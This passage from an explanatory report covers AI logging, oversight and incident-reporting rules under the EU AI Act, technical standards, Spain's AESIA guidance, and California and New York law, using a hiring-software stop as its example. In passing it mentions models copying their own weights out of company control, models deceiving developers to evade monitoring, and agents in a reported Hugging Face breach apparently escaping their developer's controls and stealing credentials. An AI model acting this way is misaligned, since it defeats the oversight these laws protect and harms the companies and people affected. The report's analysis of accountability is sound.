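| Recruiter's stop command | A means of stopping the system where appropriate; no named log entry | Whether the log identifies the person and the reason |
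| Model declining an application | No named log entry | Whether to record it separately from an error |
| Server crash | No named log entry | Whether a crash is relevant to risk |
| Applications without a score | No named log entry | Whether to pair each application with an outcome |
| Logs already generated | Provider and deployer keep those they control for at least six months | Whether the system's purpose calls for longer |

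The last column contains most of what an investigator would need to tell a safeguard from a fault. A provider could comply with a plausible reading of Article 12 and still leave the retailer unable to tell why scoring stopped. The missing outcomes may matter more than the cause, because an applicant the system never scored can miss out on a job without anyone deciding to reject her. If the log paired each application with its outcome, a check for missing outcomes would find all 300, whatever had caused the stop.

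The provider has to be able to defend these choices. Its risk assessment for hiring software should consider unequal treatment, and a stop that removes 15 percent of applicants from consideration could obviously cause it. An authority could reasonably conclude that unscored applications were relevant events even though the Act does not name them, but by then the provider could no longer create the missing log entries.

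### What the two standards add

Two technical standards are meant to make these duties more specific. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems. EN 18229-1 is a European standard written for the AI Act, and it relates the international standard to the Act's requirements. Standards are voluntary, but once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists logging among the subjects on which the Commission has requested such standards.

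The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) lists a draft of the international standard, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), in its public catalogue. The draft groups the events that trigger logging under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. These events include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, signs of unwanted bias, and a user's request and its outcome. The draft has no separate heading for refusals, but a refusal would fit under the outcome of a request, and a person's stop command would fit under human oversight.

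In the hiring example, separate entries for requests and outcomes could expose the 300 missing scores. The standard would also help after a crash, because an investigator could identify the fault from recorded evidence of the error. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technical association, logs must include error codes, severity, system context and the steps taken to handle the error, such as retries, fallback and notice to the user.

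The draft also requires the technical documentation to explain which events the system logs and why, how accurate its timestamps are, and what happens if the log runs out of memory. However, the draft has providers choose events based on risk, so a provider that underestimates a risk can still leave out evidence of it.

The European draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, defines an event more broadly, to include an expected change that does not occur. Examples would be an application that never receives a score or a safeguard that should have acted and didn't. The log can therefore include missed stops, but only if the software has some way to determine what should have happened.

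The same draft addresses the weakness of the six-month minimum by requiring providers to keep logs for longer if a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm. They must keep them until people can identify the harm and attribute it. For hiring software, that could mean waiting until rejected applicants have had a realistic chance to discover a problem. But the draft defines traceability only as whether an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An applicant might want more than that, because a system can meet both conditions and still stop for a bad reason.

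In June 2026, the standards specialist Adam Leon Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and EN 18229-1 had gone out for formal comment. DIN, the German standards body, now lists the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but its European version still as a final draft (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). CEN's catalogue gives planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for EN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European version of the ISO standard. If those dates hold, providers of hiring software will have about six months to adapt before their duties begin.

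DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) now lists a separate draft, EN 18229-3, for human oversight, including the means of stopping a system. Earlier plans put logging and oversight in the same document. Separating them makes each easier to write, but a provider that wants its log to show who used the stop button will have to connect logging and oversight itself.

### What Spain's regulator advises

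Spain's AI supervisory agency has published a more practical method for choosing what to log (AESIA, 2025), though the guide is not binding and predates the postponement. The provider reviews each measure it has adopted against a risk, decides whether it needs a record as evidence that the measure worked, and documents the decision. A provider that applied this method to the hiring system would have to write down why it did or did not log a halt by the bias monitor. An auditor could then challenge the reasoning even if the halt had not been logged.

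The guide's example of software for staff promotions is similar to the hiring case. The log it suggests records the time of each action, the user who took it, the candidate's profile, the scores and comments, the final decision with its justification, and any alert about discriminatory patterns. The log does not include candidates whom the system failed to score. AESIA's general list of useful fields partly fills this gap, since it includes system failures, the model's version and settings, and a unique identifier for each record.

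AESIA also suggests that someone independent of the system's development and administration capture the records. Engineers whose software failed would then have less control over which evidence survives. Someone must authorise and document each deletion, and records involved in legal proceedings must be kept until their deletion is authorised. The logs should also show who has consulted them, because they contain candidates' profiles and assessors' comments.

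### Reporting a serious incident

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious harm to the authorities, in addition to keeping logs. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

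An event counts as serious because of its consequences, such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The system can cause these indirectly, for example when an employee relies on a faulty output. *AI popełniła poważny błąd*, on the Polish site Infor.pl, explains that a system can briefly stop working without triggering the duty to report.

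If the retailer noticed the missing scores within an hour and rescored everyone, the provider would probably have nothing to report. If the software had instead failed mainly on applications with foreign diplomas, and the retailer had already filled the jobs, the incident might involve unlawful discrimination. If the provider became aware of it on 3 March, its report would be due on 18 March at the latest.

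Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate without delay. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system during that investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In the example, engineers could test a copy of the scoring model on the 300 applications, but they would have to inform the authority before retraining the live model to see whether the problem disappeared.

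The protection is limited because the provider needs only to give notice and can then proceed without permission. The sentence does not expressly require the provider to save the old version. It also concerns investigations, so a provider might argue that an ordinary software update the next morning was not part of one. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would go further by requiring companies to preserve a model's weights, which are needed for a replay like Anthropic's.

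The published text of Article 73 still gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for incident reporting, although the logging and retention duties that would supply the evidence start in December 2027 or later. A provider might argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until the postponed rules apply. If that argument fails, the provider might have to explain an incident that its system was not yet required to record.

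The European Commission published draft guidance and a report template in 2025. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft explains what counts as a serious incident and how the duty to report one interacts with other EU reporting laws. The firm expected the final version to apply from August 2026. The Act already settles some of the overlap. If a provider of a stand-alone system is subject to equivalent reporting rules under other laws, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

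### Makers of general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to demonstrate compliance, sets specific deadlines for these reports. Companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out of the company's control.

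The Code is more explicit than Article 12 about safeguards that fail. A company's analysis of an incident should cover the inputs and outputs involved and any failure or circumvention of its protections, such as when a system continued but should have stopped. Companies must keep this documentation for at least five years. This duty begins only with a serious incident, so it does not require companies to record every refusal or filter block.

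California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a much shorter reporting deadline than SB 53.

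| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority, which notifies the Commission | No general duty to publish |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty to publish |
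| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable public authority | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027; individual reports are exempt from the public records law |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours | State government | Annual reports from a new oversight office |

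The Hugging Face breach shows how much the deadlines differ. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July. If the breach met each definition of a reportable incident, the Code's five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July had the law been in force.

California's definition might not have covered the breach, since nobody is known to have died or sustained bodily injury. The state could have argued that the agents had evaded their developer's controls, and that a hacking test is not designed to make agents deceive the company running it. But it would still have had to show an increased risk of catastrophe.

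SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, even if no incident has occurred. These summaries could cover unreleased models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, though a summary written by the company can't replace its logs.

Illinois' SB 315 uses audits, which can find incidents that a company overlooked or chose not to report, if the auditor can choose which records to read. The AI Incident Reporting Act, proposed in Congress, would address reporting at the federal level. While it remains a proposal, developers have to check each event against definitions and deadlines that differ by state.

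### Filings so far

The compliance trainer Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, says that OpenAI filed a serious incident report in Europe about the Hugging Face breach, and that the AI Act may not have required it. The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

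The text of the Act does not settle this disagreement. The Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the market, and only a small share of the agents ran on such a model. Stolen credentials and four copied code repositories also may not amount to serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits the facts better, but a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's definition of a serious incident.

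A company that reports when in doubt gives the regulator a chance to ask for logs before they are deleted. If another company reads the same definition narrowly and files nothing, the AI Office may learn of the incident only from the victim.

Regulators have had little time to enforce these laws. The Commission could not fine makers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, after the breach, and no provider of hiring software can yet be penalized for lacking the logs that Article 12 requires. In California, the public may not have any indication of how many incidents companies have reported until the first annual summary in 2027.
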